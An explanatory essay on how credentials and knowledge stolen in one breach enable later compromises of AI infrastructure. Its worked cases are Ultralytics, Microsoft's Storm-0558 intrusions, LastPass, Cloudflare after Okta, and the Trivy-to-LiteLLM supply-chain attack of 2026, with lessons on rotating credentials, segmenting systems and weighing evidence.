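# How earlier security breaches lead to later compromises of AI infrastructure

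## What one breach leaves behind for the next

In December 2024 an intruder got into the build system of Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image-recognition models, and hid a cryptocurrency miner in two releases of its software. Ultralytics released a clean version, but two days later the intruder published two more malicious releases using a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

Breaches often come in sequences like this. An intruder steals something from a company, the company removes the intruder and cleans up, and weeks or months later someone uses the stolen material against the same company, its customers or its suppliers. AI developers are exposed to such sequences because they rely on software, computing services and labour from many outside companies. The Ultralytics case did little damage. William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits, quoted by the security company Socket,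 called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the intruder had installed only a miner both times. PyPI, the public store that distributed the releases, traced both rounds in its *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), as did the security company ReversingLabs, so the case is easy to follow.

### The parts of AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure is everything a developer uses to train, test and run its models. Five parts of it matter for what follows.

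*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Weights are also hard to check after a break-in. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that an engineer can read a program to see what it does but cannot do the same with weights. A digital fingerprint will show whether someone altered a weights file after the developer fingerprinted it, but not whether someone tampered with the training run that produced the file.

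A *build pipeline*, often called CI/CD, is the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. Because it publishes without a person at the keyboard, it needs its own credentials, which make it a valuable target for attackers. At Ultralytics, the intruder added malicious code during the build, after people had finished reviewing the source, so the reviewers never saw it.

An *AI gateway* routes requests to many AI providers and holds the keys for each. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) is an inside account of the gateway that the payments company PayPal runs for more than 12,000 developers and more than 100 models. Engineers identify themselves to the gateway with an internal credential. The gateway then fetches the provider's key and attaches it to the request without ever giving it to the engineer. Without a gateway, each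 team keeps its own long-lived keys and no one can cancel them centrally, so the gateway improves security, but it also puts all the keys in one place. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that a gateway of this general type must decrypt each request to pass it on, so every prompt and answer is briefly in plain text inside it. An intruder there can read conversations as well as steal keys. Stolen keys can be used for *LLMjacking*, which means running AI models on someone else's account at the victim's expense.

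*Evaluation systems* need access to unreleased models to test them, and the results help decide which version ships. Cesarano and Monperrus count the pass thresholds as part of a model's history, because changing a threshold can change which version reaches customers even if nobody changes the training code.

*Outside contractors* write training examples, grade answers and run tests. They usually work through a *vendor environment*, meaning systems run by or for an outside company that its staff use to access a developer's models or data. The developer depends on the security of those systems but may have little control over it.

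### Credentials, registries and the number of outsiders

A *credential*, or secret, is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a mailbox password. A *token* is a string that a system issues to a person or program to grant access without a password. The Ultralytics pipeline had a token for uploading releases. An *OAuth token* lets one application act in another on a user's behalf, as when a scheduling app reads someone's calendar.

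*Revocation* makes a credential stop working. *Rotation* replaces a credential with a new one and revokes the old one. People often issue the new credential but leave the old one working, or replace it in only one of the places it is used. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in web applications, warns that companies copy the same secret into their live and test systems, so replacing it only in the live system leaves an intruder's copy working in the others. *Atomic rotation* means revoking every affected credential at once, so that an intruder cannot use an old one to steal the new ones.

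A *package registry* is a public store from which developers install software, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Installing one package usually installs others it needs, often without the developer looking at them. This makes registries attractive for a *supply-chain attack*, a compromise that reaches its victims through software or services they trust. In March 2026, attackers published credential-stealing versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM after a token leaked through the security scanner Trivy, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

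Cesarano and Monperrus counted the outside software that AI developers trust in this way. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs done, from collecting data to serving answers, and found open-source projects that do them. They kept only the 48 projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and including the dependencies of those dependencies (the "transitive" ones) brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code and the rest of the packages another 309 million, so developers who choose these projects also take on nearly four lines of code they didn't choose for each line they did.

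The researchers assembled a representative stack that no particular company runs. Their count may overstate the number of outside parties, because using a package means trusting its maintainer, and one maintainer may publish dozens of packages. It may also understate the number, because they did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ components, and a count of packages leaves out cloud hosts and contractors. Still, even if the true number of outside parties were a tenth of 11,508, no security team could vet them all by hand, and each of them could be breached.

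### What carries over

A stolen credential stays useful until it expires or someone revokes it, which can take years, because a system that checks whether a token is valid can't detect that a thief is presenting it. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators tie to the Chinese state, read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, using tokens signed with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major incidents, found that Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. That same year, Microsoft stopped rotating keys of this type because the manual procedure had contributed to a major outage. When Microsoft finally invalidated the 2016 key, the group switched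 almost at once to phishing, which is decent evidence that revocation had shut it out.

**A breach can teach intruders how a company arranges its systems.** Storm-0558 had already broken into Microsoft in 2021, and Microsoft concluded that the group had looked for documents on how the company manages its cloud service and verifies identities. Google has linked the group to the intruders behind a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Those intruders wanted to learn where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, and where companies kept the keys. Such knowledge doesn't give an intruder access by itself, but it shows where to attack. It can also leak by accident. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a configuration file mistakenly left on a public web server can disclose which AI providers a company uses and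 at what addresses, which helps an outsider map its internal systems. The company can revoke any keys in the file, but making the rest of the information out of date means moving or renaming systems that people use every day.

**Access that vendors retain.** When a contractor suffers a breach and cleans up its own machines, its accounts on the developer's systems stay open unless the developer closes them. Microsoft suffered a similar intrusion in 2021. It had bought a networking firm, Affirmed Networks, in 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's device there before the purchase. After Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, the group used the device to capture a token and enter Microsoft's network as that employee. An acquisition is a closer tie than a vendor contract, but in both cases a company that grants someone access also exposes its network to any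 existing compromise of that person's laptop.

A company usually responds to a leak first by deleting the exposed document or pulling the malicious package. This is worth doing because it stops new people from finding the document or installing the package, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already made. Exposed credentials also stay valid until whoever issued them revokes them, and people on the developer's access list can still get in until the developer removes them. Jensen and Wang (2026) acknowledge in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026, in October, came from a key that the company had removed from public view in May but had not revoked.

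Deleting malicious code or a leaked secret may not fully remove it. ReversingLabs found that the release Ultralytics first offered as a fix still contained the malicious code, because the company had not yet located the point of entry. Software repositories keep their history, so a secret deleted from the current version of a file remains in older ones. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, therefore tells users to revoke or rotate a leaked credential first and clean the files later. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials exposed on websites, counts removal and revocation separately for the same reason and treats removal without revocation as partial remediation.

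### When one incident led to another

Two breaches at the same company a few months apart are often less connected than they look. The connection depends on what the later intruder used and where it came from. A *necessary link* means the later intruder used something that, on the evidence, only the earlier incident supplied. A *contributing link* means the earlier incident made the later intrusion easier but may not have been needed. A *repeated weakness* means the later intruder used nothing from the earlier incident but exploited a similar gap that was still open.

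In an invented example, an AI developer called Halden pays a contractor called Brightmark to grade its models' answers. In March, a thief copies Brightmark's shared drive, which holds an access token for Halden's evaluation system and a diagram of Halden's internal servers. Brightmark deletes the drive and tells Halden. In June, someone breaks into the evaluation system.

If Halden's logs show that the June intruder used the token from the drive, and that no other copy had ever left Halden or Brightmark, the March theft is a necessary link. It is a contributing link if the intruder instead phished a Halden employee's password and, once inside, went straight to a server that appears in the diagram. The diagram saved time, but a patient intruder could have found the server by looking around. A third possibility is that the intruder used a different token, which a Halden engineer had pasted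 into a public forum in May. In that case nothing from March contributed to the June breach, but Halden still had the same weakness of not routinely revoking exposed tokens.

The word "only" makes the first definition strict. If the token from the drive had also been in a public code repository since January, the March theft could no longer count as necessary, because the intruder might have picked the token up there. The test applies to the intrusion that happened, so a link can be necessary even if a determined intruder might well have found another way into Halden.

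If Halden had deleted its logs before anyone looked, nobody would know how the two breaches were related, and none of the three labels would apply. Real investigations also end this way. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the 2021 intrusion was probably connected to the 2023 one, reasoning that it knew of no other time Storm-0558 had been in its network. It produced no specific evidence, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

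Two of the labels apply to the Ultralytics case. The second round of releases depended on a token that, in ReversingLabs' judgement, the intruder had probably stolen during the first, so this is a likely necessary link. The case also shows a repeated weakness because, according to Socket, the first round exploited a flaw of the same type as one found earlier that year in the same component.

### What counts as evidence

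The best single source on a breach is usually the victim's finished root-cause report, since the victim has the logs. Updates posted during an investigation are less reliable. LiteLLM has attached a notice to those from its October investigation, warning that some proved inaccurate or incomplete and that the later analysis replaces them. A finished report can also be wrong, and victims have reputations to protect. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying that Storm-0558 had most probably found the signing key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key, and it told the Board so in November. It corrected the post in March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key.

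Outside forensics come next, and they outweigh the victim's account when they rely on records the victim does not control. PyPI could tell the two rounds of the Ultralytics attack apart because the first batch of releases carried signed records tying it to the project's pipeline and the second carried none. The missing records pointed to a stolen token, regardless of what Ultralytics believed.

Press accounts rank below both because reporters mostly relay what victims and investigators tell them. But reporters sometimes publish facts that a company left out of its own statement, and for some incidents there are few other sources.

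Attackers' claims are the least reliable evidence, because people who sell or boast about stolen data have reason to exaggerate how much they took. Occasionally, though, the way a claim is made helps to prove it. In October 2024, users of the Internet Archive, the digital library, received an email criticizing the Archive for failing to rotate keys that an earlier breach had exposed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stolen Access Tokens Lead to New Internet Archive Breach*, the sender appeared to have used a stolen token for the Archive's customer-support account. The email's arrival was good evidence that the token still worked, but the sender's further claim that it gave access to more than 800,000 support tickets still needed checking.

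## LastPass in 2022 and Cloudflare in 2023: two precedents from outside AI

LastPass, which makes a password manager, and Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, each suffered a second intrusion soon after a first. Neither is mainly an AI company, but the evidence on how the two intrusions connect is unusually good in both cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated LastPass for nearly three years and published its findings. Cloudflare published exact counts of what it had missed and what the intruder opened, and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate independently.

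### The first LastPass incident

LastPass customers store their passwords in an encrypted vault. Software on the customer's own device encrypts the vault using a master password, which LastPass never receives. In 2022 LastPass kept backups of the vaults, and of its customer records, in Amazon's cloud storage. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), anyone who wanted to read those backups needed three keys:

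- an *access key*, which let its holder into the storage account;
- a *storage key*, which unlocked the backup files and which LastPass kept, in encrypted form, among its source code;
- a *decryption key*, which unlocked the storage key and which four senior employees kept in their own work vaults.

On 11 August 2022 an automated alert warned LastPass that a developer's account was trying commands it had no permission to run. An intruder had taken over the developer's company laptop, relied on the developer to pass the login checks, and acted under the developer's name. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, along with documents describing how the development environment worked. The repositories contained no customer data, but they contained company credentials, some in plain text and others, including the storage key, encrypted. LastPass never established how the intruder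 got onto the laptop, because the intruder had tampered with the evidence and a scheduled operating-system upgrade coincided with the intrusion.

LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day and hired the security firm Mandiant the day after that. It destroyed the development environment, rebuilt it over six weeks, and rotated the plain-text credentials in the stolen code. Between 16 and 18 August it also rotated the access keys for the backups, although these had not been in the stolen code. It did not rotate the storage key until later, during the rebuild, because it reasoned that the intruder had only an encrypted copy and that the decryption key was somewhere else.

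### From stolen code to customer backups

By then an intruder had already broken into the home computer of one of the four engineers who had the decryption key. The break-in happened on 12 August, a day after the first alert, through a known flaw in media-streaming software that the engineer ran for personal use. Malware recorded the master password as the engineer typed it. LastPass allowed staff to open their work vaults from personal devices and encouraged them to link work and personal vaults under a single master password, so this password opened both. The intruder got past the second login check with a stolen browser cookie that marked the device as trusted.

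On 20 August the intruder exported the engineer's work vault, which contained the access key and the decryption key. LastPass had finished rotating the access keys two days earlier. The stolen keys worked, so LastPass had presumably put the new access keys in the vault, where the intruder could read them.

The intruder used these and the storage key from the first incident to open the backups. *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a summary by the privacy regulator of Alberta, Canada (OIPC), lists five pieces of the backed-up databases that the intruder copied between 8 and 22 September. The oldest dated from 20 August, after LastPass had rotated the access keys. If LastPass had also replaced the storage key in the same three days, the intruder, by then shut out of the code repositories, probably could not have read any of the five.

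On 15 September 2022, LastPass's chief executive told customers that the investigation was complete and that the intruder's activity had lasted four days in August (Toubba, 2022, *Notice of Security Incident*). LastPass did not know that the intruder was copying backups that same week. The newest data taken dates from the day after the announcement.

LastPass also missed the next warning at first. Amazon's monitoring raised alerts on 15 and 22 October, but LastPass was still separating from its sister company GoTo, and all but one of the people on the mailing list for such alerts worked for GoTo. The two companies were unsure who should respond, and LastPass's security team did not hear of the first alert for 18 days. Customers learned on 30 November that someone had reached their information, and on 22 December that the intruder had copied their vaults.

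Toubba (2023), in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, wrote that the intruder used information stolen in the first incident "to identify targets and initiate the second incident". The post does not explain what in the documents pointed to this engineer. The intruder also used information from an unrelated breach at another company, according to SecurityWeek's *LastPass Says DevOps Engineer Home Computer Hacked*. Computer Weekly's *LastPass attack saw employee's home computer hacked* adds that the intruder used the stolen material before LastPass had completed its reset. That fits the ICO's timeline, in which the two incidents began hours apart.

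The ICO says it has no evidence confirming that there was only one intruder. If there were more, they must have cooperated, or one must have obtained what another stole, because the storage key from the developer's environment was useless without the keys from the engineer's vault.

### What the second incident cost

The intruder needed only the company's own keys to open the customer records. In the UK alone, the intruder took the email addresses and IP addresses of 1,631,410 people, along with 248,407 phone numbers, 159,809 names and 118,103 physical addresses. The intruder also copied the vaults of 1,216,107 UK customers. The vaults' passwords and notes were still encrypted, but the website addresses were not, so the intruder could see where a customer had accounts.

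A thief with a copy of a vault can try master passwords against it for years, with no lockout and without LastPass noticing. To slow each guess, LastPass's software by default put the master password through 100,100 rounds of computation to produce the encryption key. In December 2022 Toubba told customers that guessing a password that met the default rules would take millions of years. LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000 rounds, so each guess against a new vault takes about six times as much computation. Neither this change nor a new master password protects the copies that the intruder already has, so a worried customer has to change every password in the vault, one account at a time.

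In December 2022, LastPass told business customers whose staff log in through their employer's own identity system that they did not need to do anything more, because the intruder could not reach the fragments that make up their hidden master passwords. In March 2023, it disclosed that the intruder had also taken a backup of another database, which held one of those fragments, and the key to decrypt the backup. *LastPass breach update* (2023), by a security researcher, argued that the intruder might now be able to decrypt some companies' data without guessing any master passwords.

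Thieves do seem to have opened some LastPass vaults. In January 2024 hackers stole about $150 million in the cryptocurrency XRP from Chris Larsen, co-founder of the payments company Ripple. A US forfeiture complaint alleges that an associate of Larsen had kept the wallet keys in an online password manager that was breached in August and November 2022. Protos' *Ripple's Chris Larsen lost $150M in XRP after LastPass hack* points out that those dates match the LastPass breaches. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT's figure of another $12.38 million stolen from LastPass users over two days in December 2024.

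The ICO, however, saw no evidence that anyone had read the contents of a vault, and it gave the lack of demonstrated material harm as one reason for rating the company's failings as low in seriousness. This is weak evidence against a link between the breach and the thefts, because the ICO was concerned with UK customers and guessing passwords against a stolen copy leaves no trace in LastPass's logs. The link is likely overall but hard to prove for any particular theft, since the complaint is only an allegation and a victim's wallet keys could have leaked in some other way.

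In November 2025 the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half of the £2,696,745 it had first proposed. It faulted the company for letting senior staff open work vaults on personal devices and letting staff link work and personal vaults. The ICO accepted that requiring company devices would not have eliminated the risk, since the first incident began on a company laptop. LastPass did not finish issuing company phones to all its employees, under a policy separating work from personal use, until the end of 2024. The company agreed to settle a US class action for $24.5 million, with $16 million set aside for cryptocurrency losses. *Canadians have days left to claim up to $500* (Silvestre, 2026) describes a further US$3 million settlement in Canada.

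### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

Cloudflare's breach began at Okta, a supplier that manages logins for businesses. On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare found attackers in its Okta system using a token stolen from Okta. Two days later, in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Cloudflare (2023) credited a rapid response with protecting all customer information and systems. TechTarget later noted that Cloudflare believed at the time that it had contained the attacker.

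The Okta breach had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate them all but missed one token and three service accounts (accounts that programs use instead of people), according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by its executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which held the company wiki, work tickets and source code. One account had administrator rights over the ticket system, another could reach the source code, and the third gave access to an Amazon environment that ran Cloudflare's app marketplace.

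Cloudflare had skipped these four credentials because it mistakenly believed they were unused. Even if they had been, that was a poor reason to skip them. An unused credential should be the easiest kind to revoke, because revoking it breaks nothing. Cloudflare rotated all but four of its thousands of credentials, and the intruder still had a way in. An incomplete rotation at Trivy led to the same problem in 2026.

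The intruder first tried the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the Okta breach. Attempts on Cloudflare's Okta system and customer dashboard failed, but the intruder got into Atlassian on 15 November. The next day, the intruder created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare cancelled the service account. On 22 November, the intruder installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server.

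Cloudflare detected the intruder on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, when an automated alert reached its security team two minutes after the intruder added the service account to a group of administrators. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert and found the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. They removed the remote-control software the following day. By then the intruder had been active, on and off, for ten days.

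### What the intruder read, and why

Prince and colleagues give these counts for the material that the intruder opened:

| Material | Opened | Total held |
|---|---|---|
| Work tickets | 36 | 2,059,357 |
| Wiki pages | 202 | 194,100 |
| Code repositories | 120 | 11,904 |

The intruder also copied 76 of the 120 repositories onto the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not tell whether those copies left its network, so it treated them as stolen.

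The intruder opened about one wiki page in a thousand and one repository in a hundred. These small fractions understate the risk, because the intruder was searching for particular subjects. Almost all of the 76 repositories dealt with backups, global network configuration, identity, remote access, or Cloudflare's server management tools. The tickets covered topics such as vulnerability management, secret rotation and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach. The intruder did not go after customer data.

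Prince and colleagues concluded from this pattern that the intruder wanted to understand how the global network is built, secured and managed in order to get further into it. They also believe that a national government was behind the intrusion, a view they formed with colleagues in industry and government. The conclusion about motive is better supported because it follows from a record of what the intruder searched for and opened. The post gives no comparable evidence about the intruder's identity.

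Cloudflare then treated the documents themselves as dangerous. On 27 November it assigned a large part of its technical staff to a project called "Code Red", to stop the intruder from using what they had learned to get back in. Staff rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 of them. They examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, physically separated test systems from the rest, and wiped and restarted every machine in the global network. They also searched tickets and source code for forgotten secrets, and checked the copied repositories for weaknesses that someone could exploit later. The intruder had tried and failed to reach a server in a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare sent that site's equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway.

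The urgent phase ended on 5 January 2024. Some of this work was probably unnecessary, since neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike found any sign of the intruder beyond the systems already identified, but Cloudflare could not have known that in November. Few companies could take so many people off other work for over a month.

### Knowledge in one case, credentials in the other

The Cloudflare intrusion clearly depended on the earlier Okta breach. The intruder got in with credentials that Cloudflare traces to that breach, and failed to get into systems that those credentials did not cover. Cloudflare reports no other leak that could have supplied the credentials.

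LastPass is more complicated because the intruder gained both knowledge and a credential from the first incident. According to the ICO, the intruder needed that credential, the encrypted storage key, to read the backups, which makes the first incident a necessary step in the loss of customer data. The knowledge seems more like a contributing factor. It helped the intruder choose whom to attack, but the intruder also had information from another company's breach and might have identified a senior engineer without the stolen documents.

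The LastPass intruder mainly carried knowledge from the first breach into the second. The storage key was useless until decrypted, and only four people had the means to decrypt it. Within a day of the first alert, the intruder was on the home computer of one of them. Rotating credentials could not undo what the intruder had learned, but LastPass could have protected the people the stolen documents pointed to by finding out who held the keys to anything encrypted in the stolen code and checking their devices first. It had very little time to do this, and the ICO accepted that the speed of the attack had limited what it could do. Cloudflare had 27 days between discovering the Okta breach and the intruder's first attempt, long enough to go through its list of credentials again.

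The two companies also treated stolen encrypted secrets differently. LastPass initially did not rotate its storage key because the intruder could not decrypt it. Cloudflare found encrypted secrets in a few of the copied repositories and rotated them immediately, even though the encryption was strong. Encryption protects a stolen secret only while the decryption key stays safe, and the intruder has a strong reason to look for that key.

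Segmentation, the practice of walling systems off from one another, explains much of the difference in damage between the two breaches. At Cloudflare, the stolen credentials opened only the Atlassian software and the marketplace environment. The intruder tried to reach other systems from the Atlassian server, including those that build and release Cloudflare's software, and failed each time. The intruder could try the São Paulo server because Cloudflare had not enforced one of its access rules, but other controls blocked the attempt. Cloudflare found no evidence that the intruder reached its global network, customer databases, encryption keys or AI models, and CrowdStrike's separate investigation found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

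LastPass also kept its development environment separate, with no direct connection to the systems that served customers, and the intruder never crossed between them. But the backups were in Amazon's cloud, and one engineer could get past two of the three protections on them from a home computer.

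## Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026: an unfinished clean-up reaches thousands of organisations

Cloudflare overlooked four credentials after the Okta breach, and the damage stayed mostly inside Cloudflare. In March 2026, Aqua Security also left credentials working after a breach. Aqua publishes Trivy, a free scanner that thousands of software projects run in their build pipelines to look for known security flaws. The attackers used Trivy to steal other organisations' credentials, then used one of those to publish malicious versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM.

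The FBI attributes the March attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, dates the group's rise to late 2025. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, whom Krebs cites, the group plants malware in a tool that programmers use. The malware steals credentials from programmers who run the tool, and some of those credentials let the group publish malicious versions of other tools.

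### A stolen token and an incomplete rotation

Trivy's code is on GitHub, where developers store software and run automated jobs on it. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a log that the company updated until 1 April, says that attackers exploited a misconfiguration in that automation in late February and took a privileged access token. The security company StepSecurity dates the theft to 28 February and attributes it to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. The bot's operator used the token to make the project private, delete a long run of past releases and publish a suspicious file for Trivy's code-editor extension. Both companies imply that the same attacker returned in March, but someone else could have obtained the stolen access.

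Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated credentials. BoostSecurity, which also studies build pipelines, first reported that Aqua had never rotated the token of the project's main service account, but later corrected this. Outsiders could see that one of the project's scheduled jobs had failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March and then started working again, which is consistent with someone revoking its credential and later supplying a new one.

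So Aqua replaced at least one important credential, but by its own account it did not replace them all, and the attackers kept some that still worked. BoostSecurity's correction makes it harder to tell which ones. *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked* (Cardiet, 2026) reports that CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, found that a token in use around 1 March appeared again in malicious activity on 19 March. CloudSEK infers that an automation token kept working for roughly 20 days after the rotation, and describes this as a reconstruction rather than a forensic finding. Both companies can be right if the project had more than one such token, which seems likely given how much of it was automated.

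### Why replacing credentials one at a time can fail

Aqua may have missed a credential, or it may have replaced the right credentials in a way that let the attackers copy the new ones. According to the advisory text in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, Aqua did not replace all the credentials at once, and the process took a few days. During that time, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the replacements.

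Suppose an intruder has copied two credentials, A and B, and either one opens the store where a build pipeline keeps its secrets. On Monday the company revokes A and puts a new A in the store. On Tuesday the intruder opens the store with B and copies the new A. On Wednesday the company revokes B and stores a new B, which the intruder reads using the new A. The company has now replaced both credentials and recorded the rotation as finished, but the intruder has working copies of both. Repeating these steps would produce the same result. To shut the intruder out, the company has to revoke A and B together before it stores anything new.

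The loop occurs only if a surviving credential can access the new secrets. If B could upload releases but not open the store, the company could safely replace A first. But few companies know exactly what each of their tokens can access, especially during an incident, so it is safer to assume that any surviving credential can read the replacements.

Companies replace credentials gradually because revoking them all at once stops everything that depends on them. The scheduled job that failed six times was down for about a day and a half, apparently after Aqua replaced a single credential. Microsoft stopped rotating its signing keys partly because of an outage. Replacing every credential at once would have interrupted much more of Trivy's automation, but thousands of pipelines trust Trivy, so a few days without releases would have been well worth it.

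Aqua says the attackers may have stolen the replacement secrets, but no investigator has published logs that show this. The evidence is better in the LastPass case, where the intruder took working access keys from an engineer's vault two days after LastPass had replaced them. An overlooked credential would explain the events at Aqua equally well, and the security company Flare, quoted by Cardiet, favours that explanation. The two explanations call for different remedies. A complete list of credentials would have prevented an oversight, but if the attackers were reading the replacements, Aqua could have replaced every credential on the list, one at a time, and still not shut them out.

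### The malicious Trivy releases

Aqua also publishes two add-ons that many projects use to run Trivy in GitHub's automation. A project's pipeline usually requests an add-on by a version label, and GitHub looks up the code the label currently points to. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels on the main add-on, and all seven on the other, to credential-stealing software. Pipelines that had requested the same version for years then fetched the malicious code, although nobody had changed their settings. The same day, the attackers also used a service account to publish a malicious release of Trivy itself.

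Pipelines that fetched the code by its fingerprint instead of a label were safe, because a fingerprint cannot be moved to different code. Aqua Security now tells users to fetch code this way. Microsoft (2026) agrees with Aqua that the attackers got in with access left over from an earlier incident that Aqua had not fully cleaned up. Neither company reports any other way in, so the March attack probably could not have happened without the February theft.

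Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38 UTC, just under three hours after it began. But Aqua's own list of exposure periods shows that the malicious scanner was available until 21:42 and the main add-on until 05:40 the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attackers first redirected it. Users who searched their logs only up to 20:38 would have missed three-quarters of the add-on's exposure period.

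On 22 March, while Aqua was bringing in the incident-response company Sygnia, it found that the attackers had returned. At around 16:00 UTC they had published two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a store for ready-to-run software. At about 21:40 they made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. According to CloudSEK's reconstruction, as Cardiet reports it, a service account nobody had considered compromised also touched 43 repositories in a separate GitHub organisation that day.

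Aqua had therefore wrongly thought twice in three weeks that the attackers no longer had access. It later went further and locked down every automated action, service account and token across its open-source projects, whether or not it had evidence that the attackers held them.

Aqua told users on 20 March which versions were safe, and in a post on 22 March it told them to rotate every credential that an affected pipeline could reach. Robert, a blogger who reviewed Aqua's response, notes that a useful level of technical detail arrived only 13 days after the attack.

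### Aqua's separately built commercial product

Aqua also sells a commercial platform that includes a version of Trivy, and reports no sign that the attackers affected that platform. The company builds it outside GitHub, with separate code repositories, pipelines, secrets and signing systems, so a credential stolen from the open-source project would not have worked there.

The commercial version also adds new open-source code late, after a security review. Aqua withdrew the malicious scanner less than three and a half hours after its release, before the commercial version would have picked it up. The delay would have protected customers even if the reviewers had missed the problem.

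This is Aqua's own account, and the company had twice been too optimistic about the open-source project that month. By 22 March the attackers had also reached some internal repositories, beyond Trivy's public code. Still, Aqua repeated the finding on 1 April, when its investigation with Sygnia was nearly complete, and the separation it described explains why the attack would have stopped there. That separation did not protect the open-source project from its own earlier breach, because the credentials the attackers could still use belonged to the same environment that published the releases.

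### How the scanner exposed LiteLLM

A security scanner needs broad read access to do its job. According to Trend Micro, another security company, a scanner can read the settings, configuration files and working memory of the machine it runs on. Build pipelines keep many of their credentials in these places. Malicious code inside a scanner gets the same access, and reading that would be unusual for most programs looks normal for a scanner.

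LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own build pipeline. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that together exposed its publishing credentials:

- The pipeline did not fix the version of Trivy it used, so it could pick up a malicious one.
- Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed.
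- Those credentials were long-lived and stored as plain settings in that environment.

Fixing any one of these problems would probably have been enough. A pinned, older version of Trivy would have contained no malware, and a scanner running in its own environment would have had no access to publishing credentials. Short-lived credentials would probably have expired by 24 March.

At 10:39 UTC that day, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, followed soon afterwards by a second. PyPI traces malicious releases of another package, Telnyx, to the same exposure through Trivy.

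Early accounts disagreed about how the malicious releases were published. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which the company wrote during the investigation, suggested that someone had taken over a maintainer's account and uploaded the packages, bypassing the normal pipeline. CloudSEK reported that the compromised build had published them. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that its evidence concerned how the attackers obtained the credential, while LiteLLM's concerned how they used it. An official advisory on the releases gives the same sequence, in which a token leaked through Trivy and the attackers then used it to upload the packages. This fits LiteLLM's finding that nobody had added malicious code to its main source code.

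The compromised LiteLLM releases therefore probably depended on the leak through Trivy. In March, LiteLLM described this link as its current understanding, while the security firm Mandiant was still examining the evidence.

LiteLLM's publishing token still worked on 24 March, days after Aqua had announced the Trivy compromise and told users to replace exposed credentials. LiteLLM had at most five days to act, and it may not have realised that its pipeline had run a malicious version of Trivy. Aqua, by comparison, had almost three weeks between its first credential rotation and the second attack.

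### What the malicious LiteLLM releases could reach

LiteLLM can hold keys for more than 100 AI providers. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) points out that it may also hold Amazon or Google cloud credentials, because those companies host models too. A key for one AI provider is enough for LLMjacking, but a cloud credential may also open databases, stored files and production systems, depending on its permissions.

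The malicious releases may not have reached the machines that held the most keys. According to LiteLLM, customers who ran its official, ready-made gateway were not affected because the company had locked the package versions inside it. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI on a laptop, on a build machine or in a gateway they had built themselves.

Some of these organisations had never chosen LiteLLM, since other AI tools install it automatically. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not restrict the version in a way that would have excluded the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time took the latest version.

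### How long the LiteLLM releases were available

LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, and most press reports repeat that figure. Using a public dataset of PyPI downloads, Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute window. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, when it blocked further downloads, and counts more than 119,000 downloads.

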